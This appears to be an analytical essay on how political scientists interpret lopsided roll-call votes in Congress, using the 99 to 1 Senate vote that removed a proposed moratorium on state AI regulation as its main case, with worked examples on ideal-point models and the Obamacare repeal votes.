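Members cast hundreds of votes a year and cannot study every question. John Kingdon interviewed House members in 1969 for *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* and found that they first check whether a question is controversial at all. If it isn't, they vote with everyone else. If it is, they look to the people whose opinions matter to them, such as constituents, trusted colleagues, party leaders and the administration. When none of these objects to one side, members take that side without much further thought.

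By 4 a.m. on 1 July, this rule pointed most Republicans towards removing the ban, since governors from their own party wanted it gone and Donald Trump had said nothing in public. The technology companies still wanted the ban but could no longer get it. Members who follow Kingdon's rule are not hiding a preference, and may not have one. They would probably have voted the same way in a close contest if the same people had taken the same positions. The agreement could also disappear quickly if one of those people changed position, especially the president, who mattered most to Republican senators.

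Leaders can also arrange a united vote. They commonly collect promises of votes that they will use only if the count is close. Tip O'Neill, who later became Speaker of the House, told a story in his memoirs about Leo O'Brien, a New York Democrat who regretted promising Speaker Sam Rayburn his vote on an offshore oil bill. Rayburn told him to sit in the front row on the day of the vote and wait for a signal that he was free to vote as his district wished. O'Brien found 13 other members waiting there for the same reason.

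Members can suffer politically when leaders hold them to such promises. In 1993 Marjorie Margolies-Mezvinsky, a new Democrat from Pennsylvania, had pledged to oppose tax increases but privately agreed to support President Clinton's budget if her vote was needed. It was, and the budget passed by one vote. She lost her seat the following year. A leader who cannot win has no reason to ask members to take that risk. When Clinton's crime bill failed on a procedural vote in the House in 1994, several members who had been willing to help voted no after they saw that it would lose.

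When leaders release their members after a lost fight, narrow defeats should be rare and large ones common. Congressional Quarterly selects each year's most important votes. On those from 1975 to 1998, the president's side won 26 of the 34 House contests decided by six or fewer votes. Its median defeat was by 69 votes and its median victory by 50. Leaders may also keep bills off the floor when they expect to lose narrowly, which would produce some of the same pattern. Even so, releasing members will cause some proposals that nearly passed to be recorded as large defeats.

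Leaders also protect members by choosing when to hold votes. Lindstädt and Vander Wielen, in *Dynamic Partisanship*, found that as an election approaches, House members vote with their party less and majority leaders schedule fewer votes that divide the parties. They cite 2010, when Democratic leaders postponed a vote on extending the Bush tax cuts until after the election. This supports the idea that leaders spare their members awkward votes, but it is not evidence that they arrange unanimous ones.

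According to Neil Chilson, leaders wanted the AI vote to be 100 to 0. If they told members to vote that way, many members should have switched at once and the leaders should have voted with them, whereas members following each other should have switched one at a time. The published tally doesn't show which happened, because it lists the senators' final votes but not the order in which they decided.

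### Paying for more votes than a majority

Some large majorities result from bargaining. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models a vote in which one side offers members favours for their support, and a rival then gets a last chance to win some of them back. The favours could be money, local projects or help with a future bill. The paper shows that the first side can give less in total by winning over more members than a majority requires.

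Suppose a chamber has nine members, five of whom make a majority, and the rival will spend up to 12 to defeat a bill. Members whom the first side hasn't paid will vote with the rival for free. If the first side pays only five members, the rival needs to win back just one, so the first side must give each of the five a favour worth 12, for a total of 60. If it pays six, the rival must win back two, so a favour worth 6 to each is enough, for a total of 36. Suppose too that six of the nine members are neutral and the other three dislike the bill, so each of those three wants an extra 3 to vote for it.

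| Members the first side pays | Members the rival must win back | Favour to each | Extra for members who dislike the bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 31 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 2.4 | 9 | 30.6 |

The cheapest coalition has eight of the nine members, including two who dislike the bill, so an 8 to 1 vote would be weak evidence of what the members thought of it.

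Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in the original paper's condition for when a bare majority is cheapest. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, acknowledged the error and repaired their result by also assuming that the winning side does not pay every member of its coalition. The exchange was about the exact conditions, and a supermajority can still be cheaper than a bare majority.

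If this kind of vote-buying explained a lopsided vote, the winning side would have given favours to more members than a majority needs, and done so before the vote. The 99 to 1 vote doesn't fit this pattern well, because the winning side had few favours to give and gained its last 48 votes after it already had enough. The model better explains the losing side's trouble. Even after the Blackburn-Cruz deal, the ban's backers had only a bare majority, so its opponents needed to win over just two senators.

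### Opponents who agree only on having no law

A proposal can also lose heavily because its meaning is unclear and two camps that want opposite things both prefer the status quo. Suppose one camp would gain 10 if courts read the law its way and lose 10 if they read it the other way, and the other camp's gains and losses are the reverse. If the two readings are equally likely, each camp's expected gain is zero, so any harm from the uncertainty itself, such as years of lawsuits, makes both prefer no law. If that harm is a loss of 2 for each camp, both will oppose the proposal as long as the chance that courts adopt the first camp's reading is between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, one camp will support it.

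This alliance depends on the wording of the text. Each camp openly holds its own preference, and a clearer draft could win over one of them. The camps should give incompatible reasons for the same vote, and they should split as soon as someone proposes wording that favours one side. The European Parliament's rejection of a software patent directive in 2005 is a well-known case. The AI moratorium is only a partial example. Blackburn and the Democrats both objected to the compromise's "undue burden" wording and disagreed about what federal AI law should contain, but most Democrats opposed the ban under any wording.

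### Which laws get a recorded vote

These patterns are hard to find in old roll calls because Congress records votes selectively. Clinton and Lapinski matched more than 35,000 public laws from 1891 to 1994 with the roll calls of both chambers. They ranked the laws by importance and tested which features, including subject, timing and party control, were associated with a recorded vote.

About 86% of the laws had no roll call in either chamber. Roll calls were more common on important laws, but nearly 46% of the 3,500 most notable laws had none in the House, and neither did nearly 24% of the top 500. The House took no recorded vote on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protected the right to join a union, or on the creation of Amtrak in 1970. Agreement alone does not explain which laws went without a roll call. In 1933 the House recorded a vote of 383 to 3 on the Home Owners'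 Loan Act but passed the Securities Act without a recorded vote.

For a typical law among the 3,500, Clinton and Lapinski estimated a 17% chance of a recorded vote on final passage in both chambers. The chance rose to 51% for a law in the top 500. After Congress reformed its calendar in the 1930s, the chance was about four percentage points higher in the session just before an election. About 98% of laws that gave benefits to particular places or groups had no roll call. Clinton and Lapinski tentatively suggest that members use roll calls to position themselves for elections when they can't easily claim credit, as they could for a dam in their district.

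A sample of lopsided roll calls therefore leaves out most of the agreement in Congress and over-represents subjects on which somebody wanted members' votes on record. It probably contains more position-taking than lopsided decisions in general. The study covers only laws that passed, so it gives no figure for defeated proposals such as the moratorium. But the moratorium vote was subject to the same selection, since the 99 to 1 tally exists only because Blackburn insisted on a roll call.

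### How an industry can nearly win and then lose by 98 votes

The remaining puzzle is how the technology industry came so close. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best on questions few voters follow. He studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, where managers' organisations mostly got the rules they wanted. Politicians had little to gain from mastering such a technical subject, so they deferred to managers, who knew it well and lobbied steadily. When a subject becomes prominent, as executive pay did, politicians can win votes by taking it up, and managers' expertise counts for less.

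In the model, salience raises r. While few people had heard of the AI clause, even a small chance of affecting the outcome was reason enough to support it, and a favour from the industry could be reason enough by itself. Even if the later rise in r changed no one's opinion of the policy, it made supporters harder to keep when the count was close and gave them a reason to leave once the clause could no longer pass.

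One objection to Culpepper is that salience isn't an accident, because campaigners choose which little-noticed clauses to publicise and will tend to pick those they expect the public to dislike. Some of the industry's defeats on prominent questions may therefore be due to a weak case, with publicity only making them happen sooner. Business also wins some very public fights. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and nearly 59% of voters approved it. It is also doubtful that the wider public was following the moratorium. The pressure came largely from organised groups and state officials, who can keep watching a subject after newspapers stop covering it.

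In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce over four decades to identify questions on which American business was united, and found that unity did not bring it more power. These questions tend to be ideological ones that also divide the parties and attract public attention, and Congress's decisions on them followed public opinion and election results. Business had more influence on narrower questions that only one firm or industry cared about.

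The moratorium fits this only in part, because business was not fully united behind it and it split the Republicans more than it divided the two parties. Critics can also object that one organisation's positions are a crude measure of business unity, and that companies spend money to shape the public opinion that Congress then follows. Smith himself thought that business funding for conservative think tanks had moved opinion. His evidence covers only questions on which Congress reached a public decision, so it can't show how often business gets its way by keeping a question from being decided separately, as the moratorium's backers did in the House.

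## What can a lopsided tally reveal about legislators' preferences?

Political scientists estimate legislators' preferences from hundreds of roll calls at once, and their methods treat lopsided votes differently. The most widely used scores leave out votes as lopsided as 99 to 1. A rival method treats lopsided votes as the best evidence of members' preferences, on the theory that party leaders don't pressure members when the result is not in doubt.

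### Ideal points and cutting points

Both approaches use the spatial model of voting, in which each legislator has a favourite policy, called an ideal point, somewhere on a line. *NOMINATE and American Political Development* (Everson, Valelly and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a moderate hawk whose ideal point is $300 billion in defence spending. The hawk likes a budget less the further it is from that figure in either direction.

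Suppose the chamber votes on raising the budget from $250 billion to $400 billion. The cutting point, which separates the yes votes from the no votes, is the halfway mark of $325 billion. Our hawk is closer to the old budget and votes no, while a colleague who wants $350 billion votes yes. Across all subjects, the line runs from left to right, and Everson and colleagues report that describing congressional voting has usually taken only one such line and never more than two.

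Real members don't vote so neatly, so researchers work with probabilities. A common version is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − c)))

where x is the member's ideal point, c is the cutting point and b measures how sharply the vote divides the two sides. A member exactly at the cutting point has an even chance of voting yes. If b is 4, a member half a unit to the right of it has an 88% chance. Some researchers use the normal bell curve in place of this logistic one, which makes little difference.

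Nobody can observe x, b or c directly, so a computer searches for the values that would make the recorded votes most probable. Each member's estimated position therefore depends on how everyone else voted on the same questions.

### How much one vote adds

These methods come from the statistics of school exams. If 99 of 100 pupils answer a question correctly, the teacher learns that the question was easy but learns almost nothing about which pupils know more.

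One vote provides b² × P × (1 − P) units of information about x. When b is 1 and a member is equally likely to vote either way, this is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. When the member has a 99% chance of voting yes, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, about 1/25 as much. A researcher would need about 101 of these near-certain votes to locate a member as precisely as with four votes that could equally go either way.

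But P is one member's probability, and members differ. The table below shows five invented members on two roll calls, with b set to 4. The first roll call's cutting point is in the middle of the chamber. The second's is beyond the left edge, so nearly everyone votes yes.

| Member's ideal point | Close vote (c = 0): chance of yes | Close vote: information | Lopsided vote (c = −1.5): chance of yes | Lopsided vote: information |
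|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 0.28 | 88% | 1.68 |
| −0.5 | 12% | 1.68 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 99.8% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.68 | 99.97% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.28 | 99.995% | 0.0007 |

The lopsided vote carries about a hundredth as much information as the close one about the member in the centre, but six times more about the member on the far left, because only that member is near the cutting point. A lopsided vote can therefore help to locate members at one end of the line, provided that enough of them dissent.

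Thom Tillis was the only dissenter in the 99 to 1 vote. Taken literally, the model would place him to the left or the right of all 99 other senators, which doesn't match how people describe him.

Near-unanimity can also mean that the question had little to do with left and right. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) uses a version of the formula with a separate term for a bill's popularity. When popularity is very high or very low, nearly everyone votes the same way, and ideal points matter mainly when popularity is near zero. A 99 to 1 tally is equally consistent with an extreme proposal on an ordinary left-right question and a proposal that both sides disliked for unrelated reasons.

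The AI vote is also hard for the model to explain because a cutting point depends only on the two policies being compared. Marsha Blackburn's amendment had between 51 and 54 supporters at 10 p.m. on 30 June and got 99 votes at 4 a.m. the next morning, though it would have removed the same section at either time. The cutting point had moved from the middle of the Senate to somewhere beyond its edge. Either many more Republicans had privately opposed the ban than their public commitments suggested, or something other than the distance between policies influenced their votes.

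Even the earlier split does not fit neatly on a left-right line. Susan Collins is one of the more moderate Republicans, while Blackburn and Rand Paul are among the most conservative, so no single cutting point puts those three with the Democrats and the other Republicans on the opposite side.

### Why the standard scores omit the vote

NOMINATE, invented by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, is the standard set of ideal-point scores for Congress. As Everson and colleagues explain, it uses almost every recorded roll call but excludes those with less than 2.5% of votes in the minority. A vote therefore needs at least three dissenters in a full Senate, or 11 in a full House, to be included. The AI vote had only one, so it had no more effect on senators' scores than the voice vote Ted Cruz wanted would have had.

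The cut-off is a convention. Another scaling method, by James Heckman and James Snyder, excludes only votes with less than 1% in the minority, so a 99 to 1 vote would just qualify. But including it would hardly matter, because the vote carries so little information.

This exclusion has little effect on ideal-point scores because they rest on hundreds of other votes. The scoring methods also allow for some out-of-character votes, which they treat as random error. Everson and colleagues imagine a legislator whose dovish niece offers dinner and a night at the opera in return for a vote for a smaller defence budget. The legislator accepts, knowing that the larger budget will pass anyway. Some Republicans may have done much the same on the AI ban, casting votes that would not change the outcome for reasons unrelated to policy.

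A few such votes do no harm if they are independent. Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, point out that most scaling research assumes this, sometimes without stating it, and that the assumption fails when members of the same party make the same errors. If 48 Republicans followed each other or an instruction, their votes would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 48.

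### The case for trusting lopsided votes

NOMINATE scores can't distinguish whether a member voted with the party out of conviction or because leaders insisted. Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating party influence in congressional roll-call voting*, proposed using lopsided votes to separate the two. They argued that leaders have no reason to use favours or threats on a vote whose result is settled, so members' choices on those votes should reflect only their own views and those of their constituents.

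In the first of the method's two stages, Snyder and Groseclose estimated ideal points using only lopsided roll calls, which they defined as those where more than 65% of the chamber voted the same way. This standard is much looser than nine in ten, and a Senate vote of 66 to 34 meets it. Where passage needs a supermajority, they also counted a 50 to 50 split as lopsided, because the measure was far from passing.

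In the second stage, the researchers tested whether a member's party helped predict each roll-call vote after allowing for the member's ideal point. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans with the same estimated ideal point vote yes on a close tax bill, the party effect is 50 percentage points. They counted an effect when it was statistically significant at the 1% level.

An earlier version, *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (1997), covers 1871 to 1995 and reports strong evidence of party pressure in both chambers in nearly every Congress, with no large systematic difference between the House and Senate. After the Second World War, pressure in the House was especially common on procedural votes, such as motions to cut off debate. It appeared most often on budget resolutions, taxes, social security, welfare and the debt limit. It was relatively rare on civil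 rights and on moral and religious questions, and absent on gun control. On a few subjects, including agriculture and nuclear energy, it changed greatly over time.

Technology regulation isn't on that list, and the AI ban could fit at either end of it. The subject divided Republicans as moral questions sometimes do, but the ban was part of a tax bill that party leaders badly needed to pass.

### The dispute over the method

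Nolan McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal replied in 2001 that leaving out the close votes discards the information needed to place moderates. In the invented table above, for example, the lopsided vote barely distinguishes the member in the centre from the two on the right. If a method places moderates badly, party membership will seem to explain votes that ideological differences explain, and the researcher will mistake disagreement for party pressure.

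They tested this with artificial data in *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach* (2001), a refereed appendix to their article. They simulated a House of 218 Democrats and 217 Republicans casting 1,000 votes by preference alone, with some random error. Since there was no party pressure, the method should have reported pressure on only about 1% of roll calls. It reported pressure on 73.1% of close votes when the parties hardly overlapped and members made few errors, and on about 1% when the parties overlapped widely. When ideal points were estimated from all the votes instead, the highest figure in the same simulations was 19.1%.

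The gap was just as wide in real data. Across five Houses between 1957 and 1998, the lopsided-vote method found party effects on 45% of close votes, while McCarty and colleagues found them on 9% when they used all votes to estimate ideal points. In the last of the five, the House that impeached Bill Clinton largely along party lines, the lopsided-vote method found party effects on 77% of close votes and the all-votes method on 0%.

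That zero is hard to believe, and Cox and Poole explain how it could arise. If leaders press their members equally hard on every vote, all the Democrats will look more left-wing than they are and all the Republicans more right-wing. The estimated ideal points then already include the pressure, so a test that controls for them can detect only votes where pressure was unusually high or low. The method that uses all votes therefore misses steady discipline, and the one that uses only lopsided votes probably exaggerates discipline.

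Cox and Poole also identified a fault in the second stage. The chance of voting yes follows an S-shaped curve along the left–right line, but Snyder and Groseclose fitted a straight line to it. The straight line errs in opposite directions for left-wing and right-wing members, who mostly belong to different parties, so part of the error looks like a party effect. In simulations with no party pressure, where Cox and Poole supplied the members' true ideal points, the second stage falsely detected party pressure on 44% of close votes. Their own test compares the observed gap between the parties with the gap that the ideal points predict. For the House of 1977–78, it found party effects on 28% of close votes, half the share that Snyder and Groseclose had reported. It still found some evidence of party influence in every House but one since 1877.

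Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist sceptical of party influence in Congress, had a more basic objection. According to Jenkins, Crespin and Carson (2003), in *Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress*, he argued that measures of party strength may reflect only shared preferences, because a party label can simply be a good guide to what someone believes. A coefficient on party has the same problem unless the ideal points in the same model are accurate.

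The coefficient is also hard to interpret even when it is accurate. *Measuring party loyalty* (Ramey 2026) shows that it captures only the net difference between the two parties. A 50-point gap could come from Democratic leaders pushing their members hard while Republican leaders did nothing, or from both sides pushing moderately in opposite directions. If both sets of leaders pushed equally hard in the same direction, the coefficient would be zero. On the AI vote, 47 of 47 Democrats and 52 of 53 Republicans supported removal, a gap of about two percentage points that would be the same whether leaders had ordered all of those votes or none.

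In their reply, *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, Snyder and Groseclose (2001) denied that their method placed moderates much less accurately than extremists. They argued that members vote with a good deal of randomness, so moderates often join extremists on the losing side of a lopsided vote, which reveals something about the moderates' preferences. Votes that need a supermajority also help, since some of them divide the chamber down the middle. They added that McCarty and colleagues had understated party influence by measuring it as the number of additional votes classified correctly when each party had its own cutting point. Cox and Poole independently made much the same criticism, arguing that the ideal points would already include steady party pressure.

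The point about randomness is right in principle, but the simulations already included random errors, which the reply did not discuss. For the middle sixth of the artificial House, the correlation between true and estimated positions was 0.66 to 0.89 when the estimates used only lopsided votes, and at least 0.90 when they used all votes. The method did worst when the parties barely overlapped, as in the present Congress. Anyone who applied it to the 2025 Senate would probably greatly overestimate party pressure.

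### A check from outside the roll calls

One way around the dispute is to ask candidates what they think. *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) compares House members' votes in the three Congresses from 1993 to 1998 with candidates' answers to questionnaires from the 1996 and 1998 elections. Project Vote Smart, a voter information group, gave candidates the questionnaires.

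Party and legislators' preferences both influenced votes, but party had an independent effect on only about 40% of roll calls. That effect appeared most often on close votes, procedural votes and the parties' signature issues, and least often on matters of conscience such as abortion and issues that don't fit neatly on the left-right spectrum, such as gun control.

This is the best support for the idea that lopsided votes are relatively free of party pressure, because it doesn't assume its conclusion. But candidates fill in the questionnaires while running for office, so their answers may be position-taking, and a candidate who wants the party's help may give the party's answers. The researchers also found party effects less often on lopsided votes, but did not report that the effects disappeared.

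### Do leaders leave settled votes alone?

Evidence that leaders release members once a vote is won or lost is consistent with the premise of the lopsided-vote method. Jenkins and colleagues describe majority leaders doing this on policy votes because the leaders know that some districts won't tolerate the party's position. Kendall (2026), in *Party Pressure and Representation*, estimated House members' and voters' ideologies on the same scale and found members much closer to their constituents once he accounted for party pressure. He concluded that parties weigh the need to win against members' electoral worries when they apply pressure.

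Ramey objects that tallies alone cannot show that leaders ignore lopsided votes. He looked for direct evidence of what leaders wanted in floor speeches by the House Speaker and the majority and minority leaders from 1989 to 2014. Republican leaders spoke on about 4.7% of roll calls and Democratic leaders on about 5.9%. His ideal points, which allow for pressure on those votes, correlate at 0.99 with standard ones, so he sees little ideological difference between votes that leaders influenced and votes they did not. But an adjustment to about one roll call in ten could hardly have changed the scores much. Speeches also miss what leaders say in private, where an agreement to vote unanimously would be made.

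The AI moratorium shows a weakness in defining a settled vote by its final tally. Leaders decide whether to press members based on the result they expect, and until late on 30 June they expected a close vote. The tally reflects none of the lobbying for the moratorium. The 65% rule therefore misclassifies as uncontested a vote like this one, which was close for weeks and collapsed in its last few hours.

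If Neil Chilson was right that Republican leaders wanted a 100 to 0 result, the premise failed in this case, because they would have intervened after the vote was lost. His account is unconfirmed, so it is better treated as a possible exception than as a refutation. Snyder and Groseclose used many lopsided votes, so a few arranged ones would have little effect on their results. But someone interpreting a single tally could be misled, because that vote may be an exception.

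Even if leaders had left every Republican alone that night, the tally would not show what senators privately thought of the ban, because they would still have faced pressure from constituents, governors and campaigners. Snyder and Groseclose claimed only that lopsided votes are free of party pressure.

Jenkins and colleagues tried to isolate personal preferences by studying House members who were leaving politics and no longer had to please voters or party leaders. They compared how far members' positions shifted between the final months of consecutive Congresses from 1975 to 1998. They found evidence of party influence, almost entirely within the majority party and mainly on procedural votes. By their reasoning, Tillis's vote on 1 July was the most informative because he was retiring. But Mitch McConnell of Kentucky was also retiring, and he voted to remove the ban.

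## Do legislators vote the same way when nothing is at stake?

Members of Congress regularly vote on bills that have no chance of becoming law. Comparing those votes with votes that could change the law shows how well a vote like the Senate's on the AI moratorium can predict one that matters. Nearly all senators voted on the moratorium after the result was clear.

The House passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law often called Obamacare, by 219 to 212 on 21 March 2010. The Senate had already approved the same text and President Obama was waiting to sign it, so the House's vote decided whether it became law. On 19 January 2011 the House, with a new Republican majority, voted 245 to 189 to repeal the law, but the repeal had little chance of taking effect because Democrats still held the Senate and the White House.

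### Credible votes and the rest

In *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, Gray and Jenkins (2022) compared credible votes, meaning those on bills with a real chance of becoming law, with other votes during Obama's eight years as president. They judged each bill's chances using only facts available before the vote.

They started with the 1,737 passage votes that needed only a simple majority. Passage votes are votes on a whole bill, on the other chamber's version of it, or on a compromise between the chambers. Bills that Congress has to pass in some form, such as annual spending bills and debt limit increases, always counted as credible, and so did compromises from a conference committee. For most other bills, the test depended on party control. While Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate, a bill counted if it had already passed the House with at least 20 minority-party votes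 or the Senate with at least 10. Once Republicans held both chambers, it needed 290 votes in the House or 67 in the Senate, roughly the two-thirds that can override a veto.

Of the 1,737 votes, 582 were credible, 426 in the House and 156 in the Senate. Gray and Jenkins estimated each member's ideal point from these votes, then again from all the other roll calls of the period, including procedural votes and amendments. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.97 in the House and 0.96 in the Senate, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded in *Honest messengers*, a LegBranch summary for a general audience, that symbolic votes reveal how members would behave if the policy were at stake.

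Senate Republicans were the exception, with scores spread about 50% more widely on credible votes than on all votes together. On credible votes, Susan Collins was hard to distinguish from Ben Nelson of Nebraska, a moderate Democrat, and was much further from Mike Lee of Utah, one of the most conservative Republicans, than on all votes. Gray and Jenkins suggest that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, kept his party united in obstructing Obama, and that its members' differences showed when a bill could pass. House Republicans whose scores clearly differed between the two sets of votes also tended to look more moderate on credible votes.

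To check that the result did not depend on modern polarisation, Gray and Jenkins repeated the exercise for the Eisenhower years, 1953 to 1960, when both parties had liberal and conservative wings. They classed 393 of 621 passage votes as credible. The scores again matched closely in the Senate. The differences were larger in the House, though still only borderline statistically significant, and moderates there looked more extreme when scored on all votes than on credible votes alone.

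A member who is to the right of a colleague on symbolic votes is nearly always to the right of that colleague on votes that can change the law. Gray and Jenkins think this may be because members care mainly about the positions they display, as Mayhew argued, and display the same ones in both kinds of vote.

### What a matching order leaves open

The correlation of 0.97 is so high largely because the parties were far apart. In the Obama-era House, the average Republican and the average Democrat were about 1.86 units apart, while members were typically only 0.3 to 0.4 units from their own party's average. With two parties of equal size, those distances would produce a correlation of about 0.87 even if members' positions within their party on credible votes were unrelated to their positions on the others. A correlation of 0.97 implies one of roughly 0.8 within the parties, which is still strong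 but leaves some room for members to behave differently on the two kinds of vote.

A bigger problem for a forecaster is that the scores rank members but do not show how many will vote yes. The model gives every roll call its own cutting point. Suppose all Republicans became less willing to support a bill once it could become law. The cutting point would move to the right, more moderates would vote no and the bill might fail, but the order of the senators would stay the same. The correlation could therefore be perfect even if symbolic votes poorly predicted the results of real ones.

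Near-unanimous votes barely affect the scores, so Gray and Jenkins would probably have found much the same correlation even if all those votes were insincere. In an extreme case in March 2019, McConnell called a Senate vote on the Green New Deal, a climate plan favoured by progressive Democrats. He opposed the plan and wanted to force Democrats to take a position. It got 0 votes to 57, and 43 senators, including some who had sponsored the plan, voted "present".

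Finally, Gray and Jenkins never count an amendment as credible, because they reason that an amendment alone doesn't change the law and that the final vote on a bill covers any important amendment. Their rule would put the 99 to 1 vote to remove the AI moratorium in the group with no policy at stake, even though the bill it changed became law three days later. Their study therefore doesn't test that kind of vote.

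### The repeal that passed in 2015 and failed in 2017

On 3 December 2015, the Senate passed a bill to repeal the main parts of the Affordable Care Act. According to a summary by the House Budget Committee Republicans, *Senate Amendment to H.R. 3762*, it would end the coverage subsidies, the tax credits and the expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2018. Republicans used reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote barrier, but Obama could still block the bill, and the administration had said that "he would veto the bill", as ThinkAdvisor's *Senate passes PPACA blocker bill* (2015) reported. Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, told the Senate before the vote that the bill had "no chance for becoming law".

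The Senate passed the bill 52 to 47, according to the Congressional Record's *Restoring Americans' Healthcare Freedom Reconciliation Act of 2015* (2015). Susan Collins of Maine and Mark Kirk of Illinois were the only Republicans to vote against it, and Bernie Sanders was absent. The House agreed to the Senate's text in January 2016, and Obama vetoed it. The House's override vote in February was 241 to 186, well short of the required two-thirds.

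By July 2017 Donald Trump was president and Republicans still held both chambers. Senate Republicans first tried to repeal and replace the Affordable Care Act in one bill, which got only 43 votes. Rand Paul then offered an amendment to repeal the law after a two-year delay, without a replacement. Before the vote, Paul argued that the amendment would pass if every Republican who had voted for repeal did so again (Boehm 2017). The Senate rejected it by 45 to 55 on 26 July.

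Seven Republicans voted no: Collins, Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, Dean Heller of Nevada, John McCain of Arizona, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Rob Portman of Ohio. All but Collins had voted for a nearly identical bill in 2015 (Mukherjee 2017, *6 of the 7 Republicans Who Sunk the Latest GOP Health Care*).

A name-by-name comparison of the two roll calls shows that few senators had to change sides. The table covers the 91 who voted both times.

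| Senators who voted in both years | Number | Voted the same way | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for repeal in 2015 | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| Republicans against repeal in 2015 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Democratic caucus, all against repeal in 2015 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 91 | 85 | 6 |

Paul's arithmetic was right. The 48 returning supporters and three new Republicans would have made 51 votes, one more than repeal needed, since Vice President Mike Pence could break a tie. The three new Republicans did vote yes.

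In this case 93% of the senators repeated their votes, and the result still flipped. Most of the six who switched were among the less conservative Republicans, so the order of the senators on a left-right line hardly changed. Gray and Jenkins's finding is therefore compatible with the failure of repeal. Gray and Jenkins themselves note that Republicans in power would not enact the sweeping repeal they had passed as a symbol.

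Other things had changed since 2015 besides the prospect of a real law. In 2015 Republicans could promise a replacement, but by July 2017 they had tried to write one and failed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that repeal would leave 32 million more people uninsured. EY's *Senate rejects clean repeal bill 45-55, more votes expected* (2017) describes the two texts as similar but notes that the 2017 version barred people from using subsidies for insurance that covered abortion. Still, most of these changes made members face consequences that a veto had spared them in 2015.

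The 2017 vote was also an imperfect test of sincerity. EY reports that most people expected the amendment to fail. Three Republican defections were enough to defeat it and seven Republicans defected, so no single defector was pivotal. Some may have joined a side that had already won, as senators may have done on the AI ban.

Two nights later, Republican leaders offered a much narrower bill, aimed mainly at the requirement to buy insurance, and it failed 49 to 51. McCain, Murkowski and Collins were the three Republicans who opposed it (PBS, 2017). Their votes were decisive, because if any one of them had switched, Pence could have broken the tie. Alexander, Capito, Heller and Portman, who had rejected the broader repeal, voted for this bill.

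Even a pivotal vote was a limited guide to later votes. Collins and Murkowski voted against the July bill, but in December 2017 they voted for a tax bill that cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, the central aim of the July bill. The cut was one clause in a package with many other things Republicans wanted, as the AI moratorium was in the House.

### How often members change their votes on the same issue

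In a 1978 article, Herbert Asher and Herbert Weisberg described voting change in Congress as an evolutionary process. On recurring issues, members mostly repeat their earlier votes, and change tends to be gradual. A member who has voted on foreign aid five times has already explained those votes to constituents and would have to explain a reversal too.

In *Changing minds?*, Poole (2007) used several kinds of roll-call evidence to argue that members adopt an ideological position when they enter Congress and keep it. If so, Congress shifts ideologically mainly when voters replace its members.

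*Consistency versus Responsiveness* argues that members face political risks whether they adapt to changing conditions or keep their positions, and tests how they balanced those risks during the economic crisis of 2007 to 2010. Stratmann (2000), in *Congressional Voting over Legislative Careers*, found that members' votes varied more early in their careers and that members whose districts were redrawn changed their voting to suit their new constituents. Members' positions therefore depend partly on their electorates and can change when those electorates change.

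None of this work transfers easily to AI preemption. Asher and Weisberg studied issues with a voting history, and in July 2025 senators had no earlier votes on a moratorium to defend. Many had probably never explained a view on it. The 99 to 1 vote could begin such a history, but a senator can also say that it concerned one badly drafted clause.

Poole's finding applies to new issues only if they fit the left-right spectrum. A conservative who favours lower taxes, for example, will probably oppose a new tax. AI preemption fits that spectrum badly, so a member with a stable ideology could still vote differently on two AI bills. Stratmann's work is another reason for caution, because a member with no settled view has more room to respond to a governor, a donor or a new district.

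In one way, senators had more reason to stay consistent on Obamacare repeal than on AI preemption, because Republicans had campaigned against Obamacare for seven years. Every senator had a record and a party position to defend, but six still switched. Votes on newer issues, where commitments are weaker, should be easier to reverse.

### Voting no on a bill one prefers

Some members also vote against bills they would rather see pass. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) examines these votes in the House from 1889 to 2022. It defines a protest vote as a majority-party member's no vote on a measure that the member prefers to the status quo and that at least 90% of the party supports.

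Nobody can observe a protest directly, so they inferred it by adding to the usual ideal-point model a term ρ, the probability that a particular member will protest when the party is that united:

P(no) = ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − P(yes on ideology))

A hypothetical member has a 5% chance of casting a protest no (ρ = 0.05) and otherwise a 98% chance of voting yes based on ideology. The total chance of a no is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, so a no from this member has a 72% chance of being a protest. For a moderate with the same ρ but only a 60% chance of an ideological yes, the total chance of a no is 0.43, and a no has only a 12% chance of being a protest. A no vote is therefore more likely to be a protest when it is out of character for the member.

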